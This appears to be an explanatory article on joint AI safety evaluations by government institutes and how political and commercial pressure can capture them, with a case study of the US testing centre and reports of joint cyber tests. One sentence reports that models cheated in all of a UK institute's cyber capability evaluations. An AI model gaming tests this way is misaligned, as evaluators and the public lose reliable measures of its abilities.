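# Joint AI Safety Evaluations and Their Resistance to Political Capture

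## What a joint evaluation is and what capture means

A joint AI safety evaluation is an assessment of an AI system that two or more institutions run or publish together. The institutions are usually government institutes, non-profit research groups or companies that build AI. The system is usually a "frontier" model, meaning one of the most capable at the time. A second institution's name on a report may make readers more willing to believe it. It may also make it harder for an interested party to suppress true but unwelcome findings, or to slant the report by choosing or wording findings to suit one side. Both effects depend on terms that readers rarely see, such as who may refuse access and who may publish without the others' consent.

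### How evaluators test an AI system

In October 2024 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, then the AI Safety Institute) described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The cheapest method is a long list of questions in a field such as biology. A second AI model grades the answers against a marking scheme written by experts. In an agent test, the model gets software tools and a multi-step task, such as finding a "flag" that the testers have hidden in a target computer. In red teaming, human experts test how far the model will help with, say, the steps of a particular crime. Uplift studies compare people helped by the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The institute planned to start with automated tests, which take a few days, and move on to work lasting several weeks if the quick tests turned up something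 worrying.

A model's score depends heavily on how hard the testers try. They can rewrite the prompts, train the model further, break its safeguards or build software around it, and each of these may bring out abilities that a plain test misses. UK AISI conceded that it was still a long way from being able to say it was reaching the upper limit of a model's abilities. Two honest evaluators can therefore get different results from the same model, and an evaluator who would rather not find an ability can put less effort into looking for it.

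In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish between evaluation, verification and auditing, which people tend to confuse. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation behind it. Verification means checking one particular claim, such as how much computing power went into training. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified party to assure others that a company's statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues write that auditing of frontier AI in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, though a few reviews came close.

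AI companies do most of the testing themselves. Developers know their own systems best, but they also want to release them, so outsiders have reason to doubt their results. Outside evaluators include government institutes like UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute), non-profits like METR, and commercial firms. Their problem is limited access. Brundage and colleagues found that most of them have only the access an ordinary customer has, that a select few get early or privileged access, and that companies participate voluntarily.

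The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists three uses for an outside assessor: to confirm the developer's own tests, to test the model with different methods, and to supply skills or staff the developer lacks. Only the second requires the assessor to choose the methods. In the Forum's description, the developer also decides when to bring in assessors and how thorough their assessment is.

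Developers use the results to decide whether their safeguards are good enough. Governments use them to prepare for new risks, and businesses, investors and insurers may use them to decide what to buy, fund or cover. The results do not certify that a system is safe. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for that, and testers who find no dangerous ability may have failed to elicit it.

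### Forms of joint work

In parallel testing, each institution runs its own tests and the results appear in one report. The British and American institutes' evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 are the usual examples, and UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* also lists a July 2026 joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. A pooled exercise is more closely coordinated, because all participants apply an agreed method. An international exercise that UK AISI reported in July 2025 used a common method to test AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

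A consensus text is different because its writers assess existing evidence and need not test any model themselves. More than 100 independent experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Its writers had full discretion over the content, which is a safeguard when so many governments take part.

Companies can also test each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the reciprocal safety assessments that Brundage and colleagues cite. Each company knows that the rival it is testing is about to publish on the tester's own models, which might encourage candour or politeness.

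Finally, several outside evaluators can work inside one company as embedded evaluators, with access to systems and staff that the public doesn't have. METR, working as a single outside body, used non-public material to review Anthropic's own report on sabotage risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest forming consortia of auditors when no single organisation has all the expertise.

These forms leave participants in different positions if they disagree. An institute that took part in parallel testing has its own results, which it could publish alone if its contract allows. A contributor who dissents from a consensus text has only an objection to publish. Embedded evaluators may have all their evidence stored on the company's computers.

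### Accuracy, belief and survival

People who discuss joint evaluations often fail to distinguish whether a report is accurate, whether people believe it, and whether its findings survive pressure from those who dislike them.

Accurate evaluation is difficult even without interference. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In another study that summer, it found that letting an agent use more computing power changes its measured ability. A second institution helps if it uses different tests, because two institutions using the same flawed questions will agree on wrong results.

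Whether people believe a report depends more on who signs it. A developer's internal test may be perfectly accurate and still persuade nobody outside the company, while readers may trust a report that carries a dozen official logos and contains a plain error. A report survives if its published findings are the ones the evaluators would have published if left alone. This can be true of a mistaken report, or of an accurate one that nobody reads.

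The properties can also work against each other. Someone who already controls one evaluator would welcome the signature of a second institution that checks nothing, because it makes people more likely to believe the result but adds no protection against capture.

### The idea of capture

Political scientists and economists have long studied how regulators come to serve the industries they regulate. In the classic text, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler held that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. (Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".) According to Stigler, an industry wants money, barriers against new competitors, power over substitute products and fixed prices from the state.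 In one test, he examined American states' limits on the weight of lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. States set looser limits where farmers owned more lorries, where rail journeys were longer and so less exposed to competition, and where the roads were better. For four-wheel lorries, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states.

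Stigler's emphasis on competitors also applies to AI evaluation. A developer with influence over an evaluator might want harsh findings about its rivals as much as mild findings about itself.

An AI evaluator, though, usually makes no rules. What it has to offer is information, and for that case a later theory fits better. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, made the hiding of information the heart of capture. The 1988 working-paper version sets out a model with three parties: a firm, an agency that studies the firm, and a legislature ("Congress") that sets the firm's terms and relies on the agency for facts. The firm produces a quantity q at cost

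C = (β − e)q

where e is its effort to cut costs and β describes its technology. The technology is efficient (low β) with probability ν and inefficient (high β) with probability 1 − ν. The firm knows which. An efficient firm that passes for an inefficient one can collect generous terms and keep the difference.

The agency discovers β with probability p and otherwise learns nothing. Its evidence is "hard", meaning that the agency can show it or withhold it but cannot forge it. If the agency learns nothing, it can only say so, but if it discovers β, it can either report it or claim that it found nothing. An efficient firm will therefore pay the agency to suppress its evidence.

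A hypothetical example shows how hiding alarming results misleads a reader. Suppose that half of all new AI models have some dangerous ability, and that an evaluator learns the truth about a model 80% of the time. If the evaluator is honest, an "inconclusive" report leaves the chance of danger at 50%. Now suppose the evaluator reports every reassuring result but labels every alarming one inconclusive. It would then report 60% of models as inconclusive (the dangerous half, plus the 10% that are harmless but gave no clear result). Five in six of those models would be dangerous, but a reader who still trusted the evaluator would put the chance at 50%.

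In Laffont and Tirole's account, cash bribes are possible but uncommon. More often, officials hope for a later job in the industry, have friends there, or want to avoid its public criticism. Firms can also work through elected politicians who have a hold over the agency, so pressure that looks political may be commercial in origin. In the model, the damage from several interest groups can add up rather than cancel out, so a joint evaluation may not be able to balance one partner's bias against another's.

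The model makes AI evaluations look harder to capture than they are, because it assumes evidence that is harder to manipulate. An AI evaluator helps create the evidence by choosing the tests and how much effort to put into them, so it can slant the findings without concealing any result. Laffont and Tirole also assume that Congress wants what is best for society, which they call an oversimplification. Their theory explains how a company captures an evaluator but is little help in explaining how a government does.

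Later writers filled that gap. In The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016), two officials of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, wrote that governments and politicians, as well as industry, have strong incentives to capture a regulator. The Regulatory Policy Institute's *Capture of independent sectoral regulators* uses "political capture" to mean undue political influence and calls it a key current threat. In AI testing, political capture means that office-holders control an evaluator's agenda, staff, findings or publications for ends other than accurate assessment. Commercial capture means that the companies under evaluation exercise the same control, through money, access, jobs or other ties.

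Both charges are easy to make. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers see capture behind almost every regulatory failure. To establish capture, they ask for a contestable account of what the public interest required, evidence that policy moved away from it towards a special interest, and evidence that the interest group intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it. Showing who benefited, as Stigler did, is not enough. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney told a railway president that the new federal railway commission could be made useful to the railways. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, although it proves only that Olney expected it.

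By this standard, a mild report that pleases a developer is not evidence of capture. To show capture, one would need to know what the evaluators had meant to publish and who intervened. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation (or with a wholly new regime), from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good. Reports from a weakly captured evaluator are therefore still worth reading, but with caution.

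### When a government may give orders

Most of the best-placed evaluators are government bodies, and elected governments are entitled to direct them. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) assigns policy priorities to the elected government and the particular decisions that carry them out to the regulator, with a grey area in between. Legal separation doesn't guarantee independence. Officials writing in The Regulatory Review note that a regulator inside a ministry may be more independent in practice than one outside.

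A minister may set a testing institute's budget and tell it to study cyberattacks before chatbots' effects on mental health. A government may also classify dangerous details. UK AISI explains that serious work on how an AI system could contribute to an attack often needs highly sensitive information about methods and the people who might use them, and not all of that should be published. Brundage and colleagues accept redacted public summaries for the same reason, with the full report going to the company's board and in some cases to regulators.

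A reasonable test for such redactions is whether a careful reader of the public version would reach the same overall conclusion as a reader of the full one. Removing the recipe for a pathogen passes this test, but removing the statement that the model supplied a working recipe fails it, unless disclosing that fact would itself do harm. In that case, one would expect a delay and a confidential warning to those who need it. Changes in priorities are harder to judge, because an order to drop a topic may be ordinary policy or a way of avoiding an answer. The order's timing and openness give some indication. A minister who announces the change with the annual budget can be questioned about it in parliament, whereas a private telephone call a week before the results are due avoids that scrutiny.

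### Where pressure can enter

The OECD surveyed 48 regulators in 26 countries, most of them responsible for a single sector such as energy, communications or transport, and traced undue influence to four areas: instructions from the executive, relations with industry, staff, and budgets. These regulators have legal powers that most AI evaluators lack, but an AI evaluation has similar weak spots, seven in all.

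- Agenda: whoever picks the risks and the models to test can keep an awkward question from ever coming up.
- Access: a company can offer an early version or a late one, two weeks or two days, the model alone or the safety records too. An evaluator who depends on its goodwill will think about the next invitation.
- Staff: ministers may appoint or remove the director, and companies can offer jobs. The OECD regards the nomination of agency heads, more than the formal appointment, as the moment to protect, and recommends independent panels to select the nominees.
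- Method: a weak test, or too little time for a strong one, yields a reassuring result that is true as far as it goes.
- Wording: companies need a chance to correct factual errors before publication, and the same meeting gives them a chance to argue for softer adjectives.
- Publication: a contract or a superior may allow delay, cuts or silence. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, under contracts whose terms the public seldom sees.
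- Money: a funder can cut a budget or decline to renew a contract. Among publicly funded regulators, the OECD found, a yearly grant leaves more room for influence than one that covers several years.

Pressure at an early point leaves fewer traces, because a test that nobody commissioned has no author to remember it, unlike a deleted paragraph. The pressures also reinforce each other when they coincide. The OECD officials in The Regulatory Review give the example of an election, a rise in oil prices and a new agency head all at once. For an AI institute, the equivalent might be a new government, an acting director and a major model release in the same month.

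## Political pressure on a single evaluator: the US testing centre, 2025 to 2026

CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory inside the Commerce Department. Between June 2025 and November 2026, the centre changed its name twice, lost two directors in about three months and was reportedly ordered to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Some of these events are on the public record, but reports of others, including the order, rely on anonymous sources.

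### A complaint from 2024 and a new mission in 2025

Complaints about politics at the centre began before the Trump administration's changes. President Biden created the centre as the US AI Safety Institute by executive order in 2023. In March 2024 VentureBeat, relying on unnamed sources, reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign because Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo wanted to bring in Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. They feared that his ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with strong views about catastrophic risks from AI, would damage the institute's objectivity. That summer the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal Biden's order, which it accused of imposing left-wing ideas on AI. The institute had not yet published an evaluation of any model, so neither complaint could have been based on a slanted one. Christiano got the job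 and was still the centre's head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, announced the first name change on 3 June 2025, dropping the word "safety". He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer hold innovators back. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* lists the new tasks. The centre would be the AI industry's main contact in government, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in the adversaries' systems, and defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign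 governments.

This pressure was on the centre's agenda, and all of it was public. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the centre's main role stayed more or less the same. An elected government is entitled to set an evaluator's priorities, and this one did so in a press release that anyone could criticise. The task of resisting foreign regulation is harder to reconcile with neutral testing, because officials who must argue abroad that American AI needs few rules have a reason to prefer mild findings about American models.

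The centre's published work changed more than its task list did. In late 2024 the institute and UK AISI jointly evaluated two American models. Between the renaming and the spring of 2026, the only model assessments in NIST's list of the centre's releases cover models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The list also includes papers on measurement methods and AI agents. The centre may have tested many American models privately during that year, but public reports devoted to them had stopped well before any known order about publication.

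### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic, became the centre's director and lost the job after four days. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June story reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, reports that the White House abruptly asked him to resign. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* relays a Washington Post account that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic. The company and the administration were then in open dispute. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* recounts that in February the Pentagon had in effect blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Some officials, speaking anonymously, told the Journal they thought the dispute explained the removal.

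Someone who has recently worked for an AI company has a conflict of interest in testing its models, and a government worried about commercial capture might reasonably decide not to hire that person. But it would normally check before the appointment, or keep the new director out of decisions about the former employer. Whatever the motive, the next director knew that the White House could end the job within a week. The administration did choose a scientist, Chris Fall, as the replacement. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, and the Commerce Department publicly praised his "scientific leadership".

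### The deleted announcement and the halt

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI would hand over new models before release so that government scientists could test them for security flaws. By 11 May the announcement was no longer online. CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reports that Reuters checked the website and found an error message, and later a redirect to the centre's own site. The department and the White House did not immediately respond to questions. The deletion is well documented, but the explanation for it rests on the Journal's unnamed sources, who later said that White House officials had ordered the deletion while they completed an executive order on AI.

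The deleted page recorded which companies had promised access, though it contained no findings. People who know that a test is due can ask about the results, so removing the page made it a little harder to notice if results were later left unpublished.

President Trump signed the executive order, meant to give the government a better view of new models before their release, in June. About a week later the Journal, again citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, answered on the record that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. She neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Some officials saw a struggle over jurisdiction. They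 thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing, and they resented Cairncross's growing influence.

In November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. That is too broad. The centre completed an assessment of a Chinese model on 8 July, which NIST published as *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and later that month it issued a joint report with UK AISI on another, Kimi K3. In October it released advice on handling incidents in which AI agents break their operators' rules. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, it wrote this with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft method for uplift studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands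 for "super intelligence", the term that Trump has ordered officials to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The centre's second new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, uses it too.)

The centre seems to have published no assessment devoted to an American model since June, though it does use American models for comparison. It found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then seven months old, and about equal in cyber skills to Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Readers can therefore learn from the US government how far a Chinese model lags behind American ones, but not what the newest American models can do.

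A complete halt would mislead people less than one that lets reports on foreign models continue. Readers who knew of a complete halt would conclude nothing from the centre's silence about any particular model. When reports on foreign models continue, readers can easily mistake silence about a domestic one for a sign that the testers found nothing worth reporting. But the imbalance already existed before June. The halt may have changed little in practice, or it may have come just as the May agreements were about to produce reports on American models.

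### From Fall's resignation to the White House

Fall resigned in July after three months. The administration gave no reason (NDTV, *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*), so the resignation is poor evidence of pressure. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. The Commerce Department said it might name a permanent head within weeks, but had not done so by November. This vacancy matters more than the resignation because an acting head who also runs the parent agency has less time for the centre, and has the rest of that agency's budget and programmes to consider in any quarrel with the White House. Also in July, the White House left the centre off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software flaws across the government.

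In August members of Congress began asking why the centre's public reports had stopped. The only account is one sentence in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, the November Associated Press story carried by La Nación, which does not name the members or describe any reply.

The final change concerned who supervised the centre. On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters summary, attributes the plan to an unnamed White House official, who blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, told the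 Associated Press that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

These accounts differ on whether there was a formal transfer of three people or an informal request to report. But a White House official defending the plan and former officials worried about reprisals agree that control was moving towards the president's staff. Because their interests differ, their agreement makes that point fairly credible.

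In the October report, a senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, in about April. If so, Cairncross passed on the June order to stop publishing after the secretary in charge of the centre had asked him to help run it. Observers who look for capture only where outsiders overrule the proper authorities would miss an arrangement like this, in which the proper authority invites others to take part.

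It also exposed the centre to changes in the White House. In November Trump removed Cairncross. An unnamed source in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* said he lacked the credentials for the job. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reported that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, became acting cyber director. If the October plan still stands, officials of a civilian measurement agency now answer in part to Clayton, who also heads American intelligence.

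### The case for closer control

Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security, and they had a serious case. Anthropic's Mythos model could carry out cyberattacks. Judging how much such a model would help a real attacker requires knowledge that intelligence agencies have and a civilian laboratory may lack, and publishing some of the results would be dangerous.

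That is a good reason to let security agencies help design the tests and remove sensitive details. It is a weaker reason to withhold whole assessments, because the centre's evaluations were supposed to be unclassified from the start, and the government kept publishing findings about the cyber abilities of Chinese models. A defender could reply that anyone can download and test GLM-5.2, whereas a report on an unreleased American model might give adversaries information they could not get themselves. This argument has some force before a model is released, but much less once customers everywhere can use it.

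David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could delay new models and hinder innovation. This is an argument for faster or lighter tests. It does not support the halt, which stopped only the reports and let testing continue, because a report that comes out after a model's release cannot delay that release.

The best argument for moving the centre closer to the president is that it had little influence where it was. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two strongest models off the market for almost three weeks. The centre had apparently tested one of them days earlier, and Fall was briefed on what the model could do. Yet Transformer concluded that the tests barely affected the decision, which came out of a contest among cabinet members, White House aides and business leaders. Defenders of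 the new arrangement told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump might make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. Critics feared that officials would alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, objected to the secrecy that comes with treating model safety as a matter of national security.

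No published account identifies a finding that officials altered to benefit a company, and not all of the largest companies supported the halt. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's powers and publicly asked for it to have more resources. That support is welcome to a small agency, but OpenAI also had its own interests at stake. It had worked with the centre since the Biden years and could reasonably prefer an evaluator it knew. AI analysts told the Journal that companies might now worry that security officials would judge their models too risky and slow their release.

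### Comparison with the British institute

UK AISI does similar work with far more money, although published comparisons disagree about how much more. The Associated Press put the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. Transformer put the American centre's budget at about $15 million and UK AISI's at almost six times as much, or a little under $90 million. The comparisons differ mostly because Transformer included half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology, and the Associated Press left it out. On these figures, UK AISI's budget is eight or nine times the American centre's regular funding and between five and six times its funding with the loan.

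UK AISI also has more than three times the staff of the American centre. Transformer observed that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. This may reflect the difference in resources, or the American findings may have stayed confidential.

The legal differences are smaller. Neither institution can order a company to change or withhold a model. No statute sets out the American centre's responsibilities, although bills before Congress would. Neither the federal government nor AI companies have to act on its advice. UK AISI is also part of the government and has no direct regulatory powers. It has gained influence by contributing its work to regulation and working with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre.

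The British institute is also close to those in power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. The Trump administration's defenders could fairly say this is the sort of closeness they want. The institute still published through the summer of 2026, including awkward results about the reliability of its own tests, so closeness to a head of government or to intelligence agencies does not have to stop an evaluator from publishing. Britain's record is weaker evidence that its institute could withstand an order like the American one, since no British minister is known to have given one.

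### Testing without publication

The American centre kept testing models after it was ordered to stop publishing. The Journal reported in June that it was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with other agencies. In July, two people familiar with its work told Transformer that its testing of frontier models continued as before. By October, it had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release.

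Stopping publication was the way to control the centre that had the fewest drawbacks for the government. Ending the testing would have deprived officials of information they wanted, and companies that had agreed to hand over models would have noticed at once. Pressing the scientists to soften their results would have required the cooperation of people who might resign or talk. Stopping publication kept the findings from outsiders while the government still received them. Because the centre's duties were not written into law, officials could do this without going to Congress.

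It is unknown whether the order suppressed an unwelcome finding. The case also falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture. The reported motives range from national security to bureaucratic rivalry, and nobody has described a result that the order kept from the public. Any such result would be in the unpublished assessments. If a second institution had tested the same model, it could have published its own results despite an instruction to the American centre, provided that its agreements allowed it to.

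## How governments have run joint evaluations

In April 2024 the American centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), agreed with UK AISI to test advanced models jointly and share access to them. The two institutes evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together by the end of that year. Larger groups of governments also ran three joint exercises, mainly to compare methods. UK AISI lists no further joint report with the American centre until the one on Kimi K3 in July 2026.

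### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

US AISI and UK AISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet during a limited period of access before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, and they published their report on 19 November. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests but consulted the other about methods and what the results meant. The report presents the findings separately under each institute's name, so readers can tell which institute was responsible for each result.

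Only US AISI published biology results. It used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without software tools, the model did significantly worse than human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. With tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI wrote that it was not publishing its biology findings "at this time", most likely for security reasons. Because UK AISI disclosed the omission, outsiders can at least ask for the results later.

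The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the model's release, but the public did not see the report until four weeks after it. The company could therefore act on a worrying result before the release, while outsiders could not use the report to argue against releasing the model.

A disclaimer warns readers not to treat the results as a sign of whether the model is safe or suitable for release. The institutes described their work as preliminary and partial, which was fair. The disclaimer also let them avoid the most contentious question, whether the model should be released, so a company could release a model after alarming results without contradicting anything its evaluators had written.

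US AISI and UK AISI (2024) followed much the same plan with OpenAI's o1 and published their results on 18 December, 13 days after the model's release. OpenAI had given them an early version that lacked some of the planned safety measures and had trouble using software tools. The institutes adapted their own software to work around the faults and reran the full set of tests. They did not test safeguards this time, presumably because of the missing measures. The biology part again contains only American tests.

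The two institutes' cyber tests differed on how o1 compared with earlier models. US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, and gave each model ten attempts at each challenge. o1 solved 45% of them at least once, while the best earlier model solved 35%. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had kept private. Of the challenges suited to someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, o1 solved 79% and the best earlier model solved 90%. At the next level of difficulty, both solved 46%.

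o1 looked better at hacking than its predecessors in the American results but not in the British ones. Neither institute necessarily made a mistake, since the American difference comes to just four challenges. Publishing both sets of results made it obvious how much the answer depended on the choice of tasks, which a single combined score would have hidden.

Experts from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency also helped US AISI by reading records of the models' attempts and judging how realistic the challenges were. Security agencies were already involved in 2024, but the institutes published detailed results for a named American model.

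### The Network's three exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of ten government bodies that was renamed in late 2025, began testing models jointly in the autumn of 2024. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the published records of the network's three exercises to establish what each member did.

| Exercise | Main models | Leaders | Members that ran models |
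|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | US, UK, Singapore | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, Japan, UK, Australia |
| July 2025 | Not named | Singapore, UK | Singapore, UK, Australia, France, South Korea, EU AI Office |

The November 2024 exercise was a rehearsal in which three institutes gave the same model some well-known tests to see how well they could work together. Two of the tests were probably too easy to reveal much about the model. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the model scored 96.4% on school mathematics problems in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's. When the institutes compared their code and the model's answers, they found that they had set different limits on the length of its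 reasoning and used different methods to extract its final answers. Singapore then corrected its score to 96.2%.

Scores varied more on a reading-comprehension test, where the Americans recorded 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the British 73.3. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent more time refining their instructions.

These institutes had no obvious stake in the scores, yet their results differed by more than nine points. A gap of that size between two evaluators of a controversial model would therefore be poor evidence of interference, and an evaluator who wanted a low score could pass off a deliberate gap as normal variation. Partners who exchange full records can trace the cause of a gap, as the three institutes did for the mathematics test. The Network also discussed registering test plans in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results, both of which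 would make scores harder to manipulate.

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed on the instructions and software for the cyber tests in their February 2025 exercise before testing began. Their report, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), says that this saved time and made the results easier to review. The UK ran the cyber tests, using Cybench and a French collection of 13,000 questions. In the other half of the exercise, Singapore tested the models' safeguards in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts.

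Having one institute run most of the tests avoids conflicting scores, but a fault in that institute's set-up can affect all the results. As a precaution, Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese on their own systems (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Network members also checked the automated grader's verdicts in the languages they knew, and caught errors that an institute working alone in English could not have. The human reviewers disagreed with the grader on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones, according to Adan and colleagues.

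In July 2025 the members combined common methods with independent work. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the same cyber tests with the same basic settings. Each then changed one setting at a time, such as the randomness of the model's output or the amount of text it could use, so that they could trace a difference between sites to a known cause. Most of the changes hardly affected the results, and the choice of test set mattered most.

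Singapore led the part of the exercise on fraud and leaks of private information. One model passed the safety tests about 46% of the time and the other about 23%. Two other models acted as graders, and they disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. The graders were usually more lenient than the humans.

The Network's reports are less open about which models did badly. Vij and colleagues named the two models they tested but did not say which results belonged to which, and Seah and colleagues named none. Both groups said they were studying methods more than models. Anonymity probably makes cooperation easier, because no government has to defend a domestic company's bad result. It also makes these exercises weak evidence of how joint evaluations hold up under political pressure, since hardly anyone has a motive to suppress a finding that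 isn't tied to a named model.

Withholding the models' names also makes errors harder to correct. Seah and colleagues wrote that more randomness lowered Model E's performance but not Model F's. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, reports that it lowered Model F's but not Model E's. Without the names, an outsider cannot simply rerun the test to find out which version is right.

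A government can withdraw its staff from a joint evaluation much more easily than it can withdraw public code. The American centre did not take part in July 2025, but the other members still used the version of Cybench that it had published.

Not every member could have repeated the work alone. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring guide. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises, and could not tell whether either country had wanted to. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya, where Kiswahili is spoken, was therefore well placed to notice errors but had little control over the graders. A member in that position can dispute the interpretation of the answers it receives, but it would need help to repeat the test.

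The list of national members also leaves out some of the people involved. Australia drew on researchers from a university, its national science agency and outside organisations such as Gradient Institute and Mileva Security Labs, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Bringing in outsiders makes it harder for one minister to control everyone who knows the results, although each new organisation may have its own commercial ties.

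Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise by October 2026, although the Network has continued to publish consensus documents on good practice. Singapore and South Korea did continue testing as a pair. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), their institutes tested agents on 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. Each institute built its own version of the tests, and the paper includes results from both.

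### The assessment of Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make it open-weight, so that anyone could download and run it, by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. It covers only cyber capabilities, and UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted at the time.

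One of the tests was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed from 41 security flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets credit for the stages it completes. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this field. K3 did not reach the most serious stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target, on any task. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

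The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable American models reached 28.5. The steps may not be equally hard, so reaching step 17 does not mean K3 was halfway to a successful attack. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best models had completed it six and seven times.

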